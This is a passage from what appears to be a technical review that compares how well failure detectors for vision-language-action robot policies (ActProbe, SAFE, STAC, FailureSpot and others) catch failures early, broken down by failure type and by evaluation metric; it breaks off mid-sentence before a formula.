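The extra splits also show how uncertain the original results were. SAFE-MLP's result for pi-0-FAST on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks falls from 80% over three splits to 68% over 21, with a standard deviation of 24 points. For pi-0, it rises from 73% to 80%. Part of the change may come from how the researchers chose settings. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues say that they chose settings for their own method on two splits and kept them fixed for the other 19, whereas the SAFE researchers tried every setting on all of their splits and reported the best.

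### How far the probes carry over

The unseen tasks in these benchmarks still involve the same policy and robot, in a similar environment. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also tested a bigger change by training a token probe on OpenVLA's rollouts in LIBERO-10, then using it on OpenVLA's rollouts with the real WidowX arm. Its ROC-AUC was 54%, barely above chance, compared with 73% for a probe trained on other WidowX tasks. Someone who moves a VLA to a new robot would probably have to collect new labelled rollouts.

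They would also need enough failures. In another test, the researchers trained SAFE-LSTM with TDQC on different shares of the failed rollouts. ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was 83% with all the failures, 80% with 60% of them, 77% with 30% and 59% with 10%. The paper labels this test pi-0-FAST, but the result with all the failures is identical to the one for pi-0. If the policy was pi-0, which succeeded in 82% of its rollouts, the full training set had around 37 failures and the 10% version had about four.

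## Can actions alone predict failure earlier?

In June 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced ActProbe, a trained detector that relies mainly on the robot's planned actions. In their own tests, it predicted failures from the first quarter of a rollout better than probes on internal features did, especially on new tasks. Two other groups have since tested it and found a much smaller advantage or none.

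Huang and colleagues argue that a VLA's internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small probe may learn to recognise its training tasks instead of failure. Planned actions contain no images of the scene, so a detector trained on them should transfer more easily to other tasks.

### From two numbers to an alarm

ActProbe reduces each action chunk to two numbers. One is the temporal consistency error (TCE) between overlapping plans. OpenVLA's plans don't overlap, so ActProbe uses the squared difference between consecutive actions instead. The other is action chunk magnitude (ACM), the length of the chunk treated as one long vector:

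$$\text{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert a_{t+i\mid t}\rVert^2} .$$

A chunk of 16 actions, each of length 0.5, has a magnitude of 2. Huang and colleagues expect the magnitude to rise when the policy makes oversized corrections.

The rest of the detector works like this:

1. A frozen language model turns the written instruction into 1,024 numbers before the rollout starts. ActProbe compresses them to 16 and uses these to set the starting state of a small LSTM.
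2. For each new chunk, ActProbe standardises TCE and ACM and adds the normalised timestep, which is the time elapsed as a share of the time limit.
3. The LSTM reads these three numbers and updates its state, which lets it track gradual changes.
4. A small feed-forward network reads the LSTM's output together with the same three numbers, so it can also react to a sudden jump. It gives a failure probability.
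5. The monitor keeps the highest probability so far and raises an alarm when it crosses a constant conformal threshold. The default target is a false-alarm rate of 15%.

ActProbe trains on failure labels the same way SAFE-LSTM does. It has only about 24,000 trainable parameters, and 16,400 of them are in the first layer that compresses the instruction.

Huang and colleagues call ActProbe a pure action-space detector, but it also takes the instruction and the timestep as inputs. The timestep can reveal the outcome when failed rollouts last longer than successful ones. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that on LIBERO-Spatial, a related test suite, the number of times the policy replanned was enough to separate successes from failures perfectly. Over whole rollouts, ActProbe's ROC-AUC on unseen tasks is about 99% for both OpenVLA and GR00T, but much of that may come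 from rollout length. The results from the first quarter of the rollout are a better guide to how well ActProbe predicts failure early.

### Results from the first quarter of the rollout

The researchers used up to 50 rollouts per task. For tests on unseen tasks, they held out three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and seven of the 24 single-stage RoboCasa tasks. The multi-stage RoboCasa setting has only five tasks and no unseen version. These are the ROC-AUC values in percent, with seen tasks before the slash and unseen tasks after it:

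| Score | Pi-0, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, RoboCasa | Pi-0.5, RoboCasa single-stage | Pi-0.5, RoboCasa multi-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 80 / 71 | 76 / 74 | 77 / 76 | 70 / 74 | 83 |
| STAC-Single | 65 / 65 | – | 74 / 74 | 62 / 66 | 78 |
| LogpZO, refitted to actions | 73 / 58 | 58 / 53 | 69 / 66 | 71 / 67 | 74 |
| SAFE-MLP | 77 / 59 | 81 / 68 | 74 / 62 | 74 / 71 | 75 |
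| SAFE-LSTM | 78 / 59 | 76 / 56 | 71 / 61 | 75 / 73 | 81 |
| Cosine nearest neighbour | 69 / 57 | 72 / 42 | 66 / 70 | 56 / 44 | 71 |

ActProbe comes first in seven of the nine tests. It averages 75.8%, compared with 71.1% for SAFE-MLP, the strongest competitor. Almost all the difference comes from new tasks, where ActProbe leads by 9.0 points. On seen tasks it leads by 1.1 points, which is too small to mean much because the test sets are small. The multi-stage test, for example, uses 15% of at most 250 rollouts, or at most about 38 per random seed.

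The table doesn't show how much results vary between seeds, but an appendix repeats some of the tests with the same features. In the repeats, ActProbe's result for pi-0 on unseen tasks rises from 71.4% to 74.7%, and its result for GR00T falls from 76.3% to 73.3%. Differences of this size could change the ranking on seen tasks but would not remove a 9-point lead.

Huang and colleagues also varied the alarm threshold and plotted accuracy against the average time of the first alarm. They measured accuracy with F1, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. ActProbe improved the area under these curves by an average of 12.7% over earlier detectors. This result partly reflects the type of threshold, because ActProbe used a constant threshold while the other detectors used time-varying bands.

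### How much comes from the actions?

STAC-Single measures almost the same thing as TCE, the overlap between plans, and needs no training, so it gives an idea of what the actions contribute by themselves. On the three unseen-task settings where it applies, it averages 68.3%, compared with 63.8% for SAFE-MLP, a trained feature probe. ActProbe averages 73.8%, and its training and additional inputs account for the 5.5-point gain over STAC-Single.

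STAC-Single does better than SAFE-MLP for pi-0 and GR00T, but is 5 points behind for pi-0.5. On seen tasks, SAFE-MLP does better in three of the four comparisons and averages 75.0%, compared with 69.7% for STAC-Single.

The instruction turns out to matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe separately on five categories of RoboCasa tasks with GR00T, then removed the task description or replaced it with the wrong one:

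| Detector and description | Pick and place | Turn on or off | Open | Coffee | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 68.5% | 72.5% | 70.4% | 77.4% | 39.6% |
| ActProbe, no description | 61.2% | 77.5% | 70.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |
| ActProbe, correct description | 72.5% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 64.9% |
| ActProbe, another task in the category | 68.9% | 81.6% | 78.2% | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| ActProbe, a task from another category | 59.2% | 70.9% | 49.1% | 40.0% | 64.9% |

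Without the description, ActProbe scores lower than SAFE-MLP on pick-and-place and coffee tasks and about the same on opening tasks. Its average is still slightly higher, 67.3% to 65.7%, but only because SAFE-MLP does worse than chance on closing tasks. On the other four categories, SAFE-MLP averages 72.2% and ActProbe 68.0%. With the correct description, ActProbe's average over all five categories rises to 76.8%.

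Giving ActProbe the instruction is fair to SAFE-MLP, which uses features that the VLA produces after processing the instruction. But it weakens the claim that actions are enough. The normal size of a movement probably depends on the task, and the instruction helps the detector tell what is normal. A misleading instruction can also do more harm than none, which would be a risk if someone gave the robot an unusual one.

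Giving the detector more information about the robot doesn't necessarily help. When Huang and colleagues added the position and velocity of the robot's hand, the result on unseen tasks fell by 10 points for OpenVLA and 4 for GR00T, and stayed the same for pi-0. On seen tasks, the result fell by 3 points for OpenVLA and changed little for the others. This fits their argument that detectors with more inputs tend to learn the training tasks.

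### Which measure of inconsistency works best?

In another test with pi-0.5 on RoboCasa, the researchers changed both the measure of disagreement and the network that reads it. They compared mean squared error, MMD (the distance used in STAC) and action-chunk entropy (ACE). They also tried sampling several chunks for the same observation instead of comparing successive plans. The ROC-AUC values on unseen tasks, again for the first quarter, are:

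| Version | ACE | MMD | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled chunks, no training | 60.8% | 52.3% | 68.4% |
| Resampled chunks, feed-forward network | 60.6% | 57.5% | 68.2% |
| Overlapping plans, feed-forward network | 60.7% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Overlapping plans, LSTM | 59.8% | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| Full ActProbe network | 62.7% | 66.3% | 72.1% |

Mean squared error is the best distance measure in every row. Using it on resampled chunks with no training gives 68.4%, less than 4 points below the full ActProbe detector, so the choice of distance measure matters more here than the network. A reproduction of Römer and colleagues' combined detector also comes close to ActProbe, at 71.0%.

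Overlapping plans do about 2 points better than resampled chunks when the same feed-forward network takes their squared error as input, and they don't require extra samples. The results on seen tasks are less consistent. Huang and colleagues state that mean squared error also matches or beats the other measures there, but another measure is slightly ahead in two of the five rows. With ACE and a feed-forward network, resampling beats overlap by 3 points on seen tasks.

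### Moving the detector to another policy

Because actions have a shared physical meaning, Huang and colleagues could train ActProbe on GR00T's rollouts and use it on pi-0.5 without retraining. Its ROC-AUC in the first quarter of each rollout ranged from 58.1% to 70.2% across six task categories. A feature probe normally can't transfer between models this way, because the same position in two models' feature vectors has no shared meaning.

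Detectors still perform much worse when transferred between policies, even when both policies run in the same simulator. A detector trained on pi-0.5's own rollouts reaches 70% on seen tasks and 74% on unseen ones. Varied training tasks also help. Within GR00T's rollouts, detectors trained on pick-and-place, opening, and turning appliances on or off transferred best to other task categories.

### Twenty-four trials on a real robot

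Huang and colleagues ran GR00T on a Unitree G1-D, a humanoid robot with two arms, and had it put a yellow pear or a milk carton in a dish. They recorded 12 trials of each task, then ran the detectors on the recordings. The detectors' training data and thresholds came entirely from RoboCasa, where the simulated robot is a single Franka arm. A detector counted as correct if it raised an alarm on a failed trial or raised none on a successful one.

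| Task | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pear | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Milk carton | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

ActProbe was right more often than the other detectors, but less often than the better of two detectors that ignore the robot, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does. The first is right on every failure and the second on every success, so at least one of them must be right at least 12 times out of 24.

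STAC-Single did so badly that reversing its alarms would have made it right 23 times. The paper doesn't give the number of successes and failures, so it's hard to know why. Perhaps nearly all the trials had the same outcome and the threshold from simulation was at the wrong level. In that case, the test shows how badly thresholds carry over to a new robot and very little about which score is better.

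In a second, more forgiving application, the researchers used ActProbe while fine-tuning GR00T on one simulated task by reinforcement learning, stopping rollouts early when they looked certain to fail. Training matched the default schedule's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions. Part of this reduction came from starting a new rollout as soon as one succeeded, which needs no failure detector. The researchers also retrained ActProbe at every training step, so the experiment doesn't test how well a fixed detector carries over.

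### What other groups found

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested ActProbe, STAC-Single, both SAFE probes and logpZO on pi-0 and OpenVLA, using LIBERO-10 with three seen tasks and seven unseen ones. They also labeled the rollouts frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly went off course and when it recovered, if it did. With these labels, they could calculate ROC-AUC for single timesteps as well as whole rollouts. The timestep version is the probability that a randomly chosen failing timestep scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

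Their own detector, FailureSpot, reads internal features, but its first round of training uses rough labels computed from the size and consistency of the actions. It then trains on hand-marked failure times for a small number of rollouts, those on which it is least certain. On unseen tasks, the results are:

| Detector | Pi-0, rollouts | Pi-0, timesteps | OpenVLA, rollouts | OpenVLA, timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
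| ActProbe | 69.5% | 55.4% | 58.5% | 64.6% |
| STAC-Single | 64.2% | 64.2% | – | – |
| SAFE-MLP | 67.7% | 76.6% | 54.5% | 64.7% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 63.2% | 70.0% | 57.2% | 67.7% |
| LogpZO | 67.3% | 69.8% | 54.8% | 63.4% |
| FailureSpot-MLP | 81.8% | 90.5% | 50.3% | 63.0% |
| FailureSpot-LSTM | 78.6% | 84.3% | 56.1% | 66.5% |

ActProbe beats SAFE-MLP on whole rollouts, by 2 points for pi-0 and 4 points for OpenVLA. On single timesteps, it matches SAFE-MLP for OpenVLA but trails it by 21 points for pi-0, where it barely beats chance.

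The timestep measure may favor SAFE-MLP because its score is a running total that can only rise, and most failing timesteps come late in a rollout. But SAFE-LSTM, which has no running total, also beats ActProbe by 15 points with pi-0. Another possible reason is that a robot can miss an object and then carry on smoothly, so its actions look normal again while every later timestep still counts as failure. Ma and colleagues don't report first-quarter ROC-AUC, so their experiment doesn't exactly repeat the original.

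The FailureSpot ablation shows a problem for any detector that assumes bad actions are large or inconsistent. When FailureSpot was trained only on the rough action labels, its ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was 73 to 76% for pi-0-FAST but 30 to 42% for pi-0. Pi-0-FAST often fails by swinging the arm around, while pi-0 tends to repeat a failed grasp, with plans that agree closely. The same action pattern can indicate failure in one policy and success in another. ActProbe can learn from labels which outcome a pattern indicates, but a version trained on one of these policies might well fail on the other.

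The rough labels were still a useful starting point. After training on the hand-marked failures, FailureSpot-MLP reached 90.5% on pi-0's unseen timesteps, compared with 80.1% when its first round of training used ordinary rollout labels.

Podolinsky and colleagues test early warning more directly. They used Google's vision-language model Gemini to mark when failures occur in their videos, and they credit a detector only for alarms before the failure. Their metric is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A failure score unrelated to the outcome would average roughly 20% or less.

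ActProbe does worse than SAFE-MLP in all five simulated settings, on both seen and unseen tasks. On unseen tasks, ActProbe averages 21%, compared with 38% for SAFE-MLP and 26% for STAC. On seen tasks, ActProbe averages 23% and SAFE-MLP 61%. The copy of ActProbe in this comparison takes up 0.09 MB, about the right size for the full detector, so it probably uses the task description.

Three of the five settings come from LIBERO-X, a suite with 218 tasks and, in this dataset, fewer than 15 rollouts per task on average. Having so few rollouts could hurt ActProbe, which gained more than SAFE-MLP from extra rollouts in Huang and colleagues' tests. But ActProbe also loses on LIBERO-10, by 13 points with pi-0.5 and 9 with GR00T. FailureSpot also loses its lead, averaging 29% on unseen tasks, below both SAFE probes.

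*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) didn't test ActProbe, but it compared other action scores with feature probes on pi-0.5. On unseen tasks in VLABench, another simulated suite, whole-rollout ROC-AUC was 90% for SAFE-MLP, 84% for ACE and 48% for STAC. ACE used no failure labels and beat logpZO, the novelty score on internal features, by 21 points. The paper's own probe matched SAFE-MLP at 90%, also without failure labels. It estimates from the internal features how much of the task remains and raises the score when the robot falls behind schedule, so part of its success may come from tracking elapsed time.

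Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how many failures each feature probe caught early in a rollout, with false alarms held to 5%. By the end of the first quarter, SAFE-LSTM had caught 11% of failures, and SAFE-MLP and the progress probe had caught none. By halfway, SAFE-LSTM had caught 37%, SAFE-MLP 8% and the progress probe 19%. ACE and STAC weren't timed this way, but the results show that it is hard to get useful alarms that early, even from scores that separate failed and successful rollouts well once the whole rollout is available.

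Most of the comparisons so far give the feature probes failure labels. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares an action score with a feature score, neither of which uses failure labels. The action score is the gap between overlapping plans, divided by the speed of the movement. The feature score is a Mahalanobis distance from the policy's training data. On real robots, the action score was more accurate for block assembly and cup handling, while the feature score was more accurate for a long task with a drawer.

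The action score reacts slowly to failures because it needs heavy smoothing. Policies sometimes change their plans during successful rollouts, so Seligmann and colleagues gave each new value a weight of only 10%. If the gap between plans suddenly rises and stays high, the smoothed score takes seven planning steps to cover half of the rise. The feature score needs no smoothing. On a kitchen task with a VLA called X-VLA, both scores separated failures from successes perfectly, but the feature score did better on a measure that also accounts for detection time.

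## Which kinds of failure does each family catch or miss?

Action-output scores do best when the robot moves erratically, while embedding-based scores do better when the movements look normal but something in the scene has gone wrong, such as a spill. Few experiments isolate one kind of failure, so much of the evidence comes from tasks where a particular failure is common.

### Erratic failures and failures of progress

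*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2025) divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, and the arm may jitter or hit something. In a task progression failure, successive plans are consistent but don't achieve the task. The robot may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place.

The Sentinel monitor uses STAC to detect erratic failures and a vision-language model to detect failures to make progress, and it stops the robot if either raises an alarm. The researchers tested it with diffusion policies on three simulated tasks (PushT, closing a box and covering an object) and one task in which a real robot pushed a chair. To provoke failures, they changed the size or starting position of the objects.

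Agia's thesis gives the most detailed results for the box-closing task, where the failures were mostly erratic. The policy succeeded in 91% of attempts with normal boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, the share of successes that set off an alarm, and the average time of the first alarm.

| Score | Normal boxes | Unfamiliar boxes |
|---|---|---|
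| **Action output** | | |
| STAC | 100% / 6% / 7 s | 99% / 7% / 15 s |
| Minimum distance between successive plans | 100% / 3% / 5 s | 100% / 73% / 12 s |
| Variance of sampled actions | 33% / 6% / 14 s | 28% / 0% / 17 s |
| **Similarity to successful rollouts** | | |
| Features from the policy's encoder | 25% / 2% / 16 s | 100% / 100% / 2 s |
| CLIP image features | 100% / 5% / 16 s | 100% / 100% / 8 s |
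| ResNet image features | 100% / 5% / 18 s | 100% / 100% / 16 s |
| **Vision-language model** | | |
| GPT-4o, shown a video | 100% / 11% / 21 s | 69% / 5% / 21 s |

The researchers used CLIP and ResNet, two general-purpose image networks, in place of the policy's own encoder. With unfamiliar boxes, all three embedding scores raised an alarm on every rollout, whether it succeeded or failed.

On PushT, by contrast, scoring embeddings by their similarity to successful rollouts worked well, although STAC was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90%. On the real chair task, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes, but that comparison included no embedding score.

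STAC did much worse on failures of progress. In the box and covering tasks, where the researchers' changes mainly led to this kind of failure, it caught only 44%. They added the vision-language model to catch more of them. The model judges whether the robot is still on course from a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. With it, Sentinel caught 93% of these failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms.

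GPT-4o needs the video. When it saw only a single image from the box task, it raised an alarm on every rollout. It is also slow, averaging 14 seconds per response. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stuck robot usually needs help less urgently than a thrashing one.

Failures of progress are defined as all failures that aren't erratic, so stalls, wrong placements and aimless drifting all count towards the 44%. STAC may catch some of these much more often than others. The definition also makes STAC's success on erratic failures less surprising, because STAC measures the inconsistency that makes a failure erratic.

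Later tests have found STAC less reliable. In Römer and colleagues' tests, which added up its scores differently, its balanced accuracy was only 71% on PushT but remained good on the chair task. STAC has done worse on VLAs, apart from its good results with pi-0-FAST. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' real-robot tests with pi-0.5, its ROC-AUC for telling failing moments from normal ones ranged from 31% to 59% across six tasks. Those tests can't show whether STAC is worse at catching erratic failures in VLAs or VLAs fail erratically less often.

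### How often each kind of failure occurs

Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to sort failures into ten types. These are the most common, as a percentage of all failures:

| Failure type | Pi-0.5, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-X | GR00T, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck or making no progress | 25% | 30% | 14% | 12% |
| Object dropped, knocked over or pushed away | 18% | 18% | 11% | 9% |
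| Failed grasp | 17% | 13% | 9% | 57% |
| Placed or inserted wrongly | 14% | 16% | 10% | 11% |
| Wrong destination | 14% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Wrong object | 0% | 2% | 37% | 1% |
| Number of failures | 110 | 169 | 1,258 | 254 |

The LIBERO-10 rollouts include some with a partly blocked camera, which the researchers added because both policies rarely failed otherwise.

The main comparison reports detection results by task and by how new the task is, but not by failure type. Even a breakdown by failure type wouldn't fully show which failures each family catches, because "stuck" covers both oscillating, which STAC should catch, and freezing, which it should miss.

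The researchers also trained their own probe, VLA-TuG, to predict the type of failure from a VLA's internal features, to test whether those features contain more than a general sign of trouble. LIBERO-X had seven classes after rare types were merged, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. At the first alarm, VLA-TuG's balanced accuracy was 34 to 36% on seen tasks and 20 to 26% on new ones. On the real robot, with five classes, it was 54% on seen tasks but only 22% on new ones, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. The features therefore contain some information about the type of failure, but most of it is tied to familiar tasks.

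### Jitter and repeated replanning

When a robot jitters, its successive plans are inconsistent, so consistency scores should rise quickly. Its features may look normal at first, because a successful robot might pass through the same positions. They should become unusual only when the jitter has moved the arm or an object somewhere strange.

The results for normal boxes fit this account. STAC caught every failure, taking 7 seconds on average, while the CLIP and ResNet scores took more than twice as long. The score based on the policy's own encoder missed three quarters of the failures. Normal boxes are a fairer test because the embedding scores can't catch failures just by reacting to an unfamiliar box. But only 9% of those rollouts failed, so the detection rates are based on few cases.

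Large erratic movements seem easier for embedding-based scores to detect, because these movements change the images as well as the plans. That may be why STAC and the best embedding scores did about equally well in *SAFE* on pi-0-FAST, which often fails this way.

### A missed grasp followed by confident placing

When a robot misses its grasp and carries on as if it were holding the object, the policy's features should show that the gripper is empty even if the actions look normal. The example rollouts in *SAFE* are not enough to determine how often each score would catch this failure.

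The best data on failed grasps come from Podolinsky and colleagues' real robot, where failed grasps made up more than half of the failures. On their early-warning measure, VLA-TuG caught an average of 48% of failures on seen tasks, and SAFE-LSTM and nearest-neighbour distance each caught about 45%. An uninformative score would catch roughly 20% at most. On new tasks, VLA-TuG caught 26%, SAFE-LSTM 25% and nearest-neighbour distance 8%.

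The researchers hadn't saved the action chunks, so there are no action-score results to compare with these. Their measure also counts only alarms raised before the mistake, so it can't show whether a score rises once the robot is carrying nothing.

Bhardwaj and colleagues do count what happens after the mistake, because they marked by hand when each failure occurred and treated every later moment as failing. On a real-robot task of putting a knife in a bowl, logpZO on internal features separated failing from normal moments with a ROC-AUC of 94%, compared with 68% for action-chunk entropy (ACE) and 57% for STAC. This fits the idea that features reveal mistakes that actions don't, but the figures combine every kind of failure on the task and come from only ten failed rollouts.

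### Reaching for the wrong object

A robot that misinterprets its instruction may plan consistently and move smoothly towards the wrong object. Scores based on disagreement between plans or unusually large movements would miss this mistake. The VLA's features combine the instruction with the images, so they could contain signs of a mismatch.

LIBERO-X is a useful test because 49% of its failures involve the wrong object or the wrong destination. The researchers held out individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as stacking. These are the results on the same measure of early warning:

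| Score | Seen tasks | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 68% | 40% | 47% | 39% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 64% | 40% | 41% | 30% |
| SAFE-MLP | 57% | 42% | 46% | 24% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68% | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| STAC | 24% | 28% | 29% | 22% |
| ActProbe | 15% | 23% | 14% | 14% |

The two action scores perform about as well as an uninformative score throughout. The probes do much better, though part of their lead on seen tasks may come from recognising instructions that the policy often fails to carry out.

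Wrong-object failures also leave little time for a warning. They happen after 5.8 seconds on average, while most other types take 12 seconds or more. A consistency score may be at a particular disadvantage because it needs several plans to compare.

Results on LIBERO-10 only partly support this explanation. With pi-0.5, which never chose the wrong object there, STAC caught 36% of failures on new tasks, close to SAFE-MLP's 40%. But with GR00T, which rarely chose the wrong object, STAC caught only 18% and SAFE-MLP caught 39%. Something besides wrong-object choices must also be causing STAC to miss failures.

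### Freezing and looping

A frozen robot can produce almost the same plan repeatedly, which gives it a very low inconsistency score. Its features may also look normal, because a successful robot might briefly be in the same position. A robot that repeats a failed grasp causes a similar problem, since each attempt may look fine by itself. A monitor needs to keep track of time to catch either failure.

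Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe does this directly. A linear function of the VLA's features estimates the share of the task that remains, $\hat\zeta_t$. The monitor compares this with the share that should remain at time $t$, given the average length $\mu_T$ of successful demonstrations:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

Suppose successful demonstrations take 20 seconds on average, and the robot freezes after 10 seconds, halfway through the task. The probe keeps estimating that half the task remains. The score is 0 at 10 seconds and rises to 0.3 by 16 seconds, when only 20% of the task should remain.

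The features don't change during those six seconds, so the score rises only because time has passed. It would also rise for a robot that was slow but eventually succeeded. The researchers didn't test stalls separately, so the case for using the probe to detect them is based mainly on its design.

STAC's 44% on failures of progress is the closest available result for action scores on freezing, but that category also includes other failures. Feature probes also outperform ActProbe in Ma and colleagues' timestep results for pi-0, which often repeats failed grasps.

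*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how a simulator could provide better data. Mahato and Ren log a stall when the robot gets less than 0.015 simulator units closer to its target over 25 steps, and they have similar rules for drops and wrong objects. They use these events to set failure times but combine them in their results. Scoring each type separately would be a simple extension once someone had checked the automatic labels.

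### Dropped and spilled objects

When something falls, the observations change at once, which is why logpZO jumped in Xu and colleagues' examples. The actions change only if the policy responds.

Three of Bhardwaj and colleagues' real tasks go further, because the robot had to avoid spilling something. These are the ROC-AUC values for telling failing moments from normal ones:

| Score | Moving an open candy bag | Moving an open coffee bag | Pouring coffee beans |
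|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO on internal features | 90% | 72% | 74% |
| Progress probe | 92% | 66% | 26% |
| SAFE-MLP | 72% | 39% | 38% |
| ACE | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| STAC | 31% | 57% | 34% |

LogpZO beats both action scores on all three tasks, but the other feature scores don't consistently beat them. A spill may have little effect on the progress probe if the features still match those of a robot on schedule. SAFE-MLP does poorly on both coffee tasks even though it was trained on labelled failures.

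Oddly, the progress probe scored 26% on pouring when its training data included that task, but 84% when it was trained only on other tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the 26% is low because spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the features much, but that can't explain why the probe did so much worse with pouring in its training data. With ten failures per task, a few unusual rollouts could have a large effect.

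### Unfamiliar scenes that the policy handles well

When a policy copes with an unfamiliar scene, a score that measures distance from earlier successes will still rise. The policy's actions should stay consistent, so an action score is less likely to raise a false alarm. The most extreme result came from the unfamiliar boxes, where the embedding scores raised false alarms on every success and STAC did so on 7%. Römer and colleagues' novelty score on policy embeddings did better. On average, it was higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in changed ones.

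*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) shows how common these successes can be. The study ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks with seven kinds of change, including a different background, camera position, lighting, layout or wording of the instruction. The policy succeeded in 751 of 1,400 rollouts. A classifier using the VLA's features could recognise a changed scene before the robot moved, with a ROC-AUC of 95%, but a monitor that raised an alarm for every changed scene would have given a false alarm in more than half of these rollouts.

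Trained probes also raise more false alarms on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues set a constant threshold for VLA-TuG on LIBERO-X, targeting a 20% false-alarm rate. VLA-TuG raised alarms on 19% of successful runs on seen tasks and 37% on new ones.

A probe can raise too many warnings even when the images are normal. Mahato and Ren's best probe averaged 3.3 separate warnings per episode with normal images, partly because they set the threshold for individual steps. If 5% of steps can exceed the threshold, a 300-step episode could have 15 such steps. Some of the probe's warnings may have been correct, because the policy failed in 43 of the 100 episodes with normal images in their main test.

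One way to deal with unfamiliar scenes is to include them in training. According to Zhu and colleagues, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash and colleagues, 2026) adds contrast sets, examples with deliberate visual or language changes, to a probe's training and calibration data. This could teach the probe to ignore irrelevant changes if the contrast sets resemble the changes the robot later encounters.

### Unfamiliar scenes that lead to failure

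When a scene is unfamiliar, the features should be unusual from the start, while the actions may become uncertain or remain wrong with high confidence. An embedding score that flags every unfamiliar scene will catch all of these failures, so a harder test is whether the score can predict which rollouts in those scenes will fail, or when.

Mahato and Ren tested whether an embedding-based score and an action score could detect when a failure was near. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered its success rate on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57% to 17%. Then they trained a linear probe on one layer of internal features to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within failed episodes, the probe separated the last 15 steps before the logged failure from other steps with a ROC-AUC of 97%. The action score, which measured how much the policy's action varied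 when they slightly shifted the image, got 50%, no better than chance.

The gap probably overstates the advantage of features. The probe's training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so some may have been nearly identical. If no specific mistake triggered a label, the researchers set the failure time at the end of the episode, so a probe could do well by recognising late stages of an episode. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's score fell to 69%.

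An action score can also work under changed conditions. With the unfamiliar boxes, STAC caught 99% of failures and, unlike the embedding scores, classified most successes correctly. The two studies used different policies, and their action scores measured different things, so the chance-level result for sensitivity to image shifts is weak evidence of how well STAC would have done with the covered camera.

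Zhu and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict which of their 1,400 changed rollouts would fail. After 60 of at most 220 actions, a simple model reached a ROC-AUC of 79% on tasks it hadn't trained on. It used the size and variability of the robot's movements, how often the gripper switched between opening and closing, and the kind of change, which it predicted from the VLA's features from the first image and instruction. The 79% therefore doesn't come from actions alone. Adding internal features from the rollout raised the ROC-AUC to 85%.

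### The evidence by failure type

In this table, "measured" means an experiment isolated the failure type or nearly did. "Suggestive" means the evidence comes from example rollouts, a score's design, or tests that mix several failure types.

| Situation | Distance and novelty scores on features | Trained feature probes | Action-output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter and repeated replanning | Measured: late or missed in familiar scenes | Suggestive: caught when movements are large | Measured: STAC catches nearly all |
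| Missed grasp, then confident placing | Suggestive: some warning on seen tasks, none on new ones | Suggestive: some warning on seen tasks, little on new ones | Unknown |
| Wrong object or destination | Suggestive: caught mainly on seen tasks | Suggestive: caught, but less often on new tasks | Suggestive: mostly missed |
| Freezing or looping | Unknown | Suggestive: caught if the probe tracks progress | Suggestive: STAC misses more than half |
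| Dropped or spilled object | Suggestive: logpZO catches many | Suggestive: varies widely by task | Suggestive: mostly missed |
| Unfamiliar scene, policy succeeds | Measured: false alarms on every success in one task | Measured: more false alarms than intended | Measured: few false alarms from STAC in one task |
| Unfamiliar scene, policy fails | Measured: caught, but often by flagging everything | Measured: strong for a familiar change, weaker for a new one | Measured: STAC strong in one task, sensitivity to image shifts at chance in another |

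## How much does the ranking depend on the metric and the test setup?

Changing the metric can change which score ranks first, even when every alarm stays the same. The test setup also matters. Failed rollouts often last longer than successful ones, so a score that merely rises over time can appear to detect failure.

### Accuracy against speed

Take two invented detectors:

| Detector | Failures caught | Average time of those alarms | False alarms on successes |
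|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 10% |
| B | 70% | 0.3 | 20% |

Balanced accuracy ignores the alarm times and favours A, by 90% to 75%. Römer and colleagues introduced timestep-wise accuracy to give credit for speed. A caught failure counts as one minus the time of the alarm, so a catch at 0.3 is worth 0.7 and a catch at 0.9 is worth only 0.1. If $N$ is the number of failed rollouts, $t_i$ is the alarm time for caught failure $i$, and TNR is the true negative rate, the formula is

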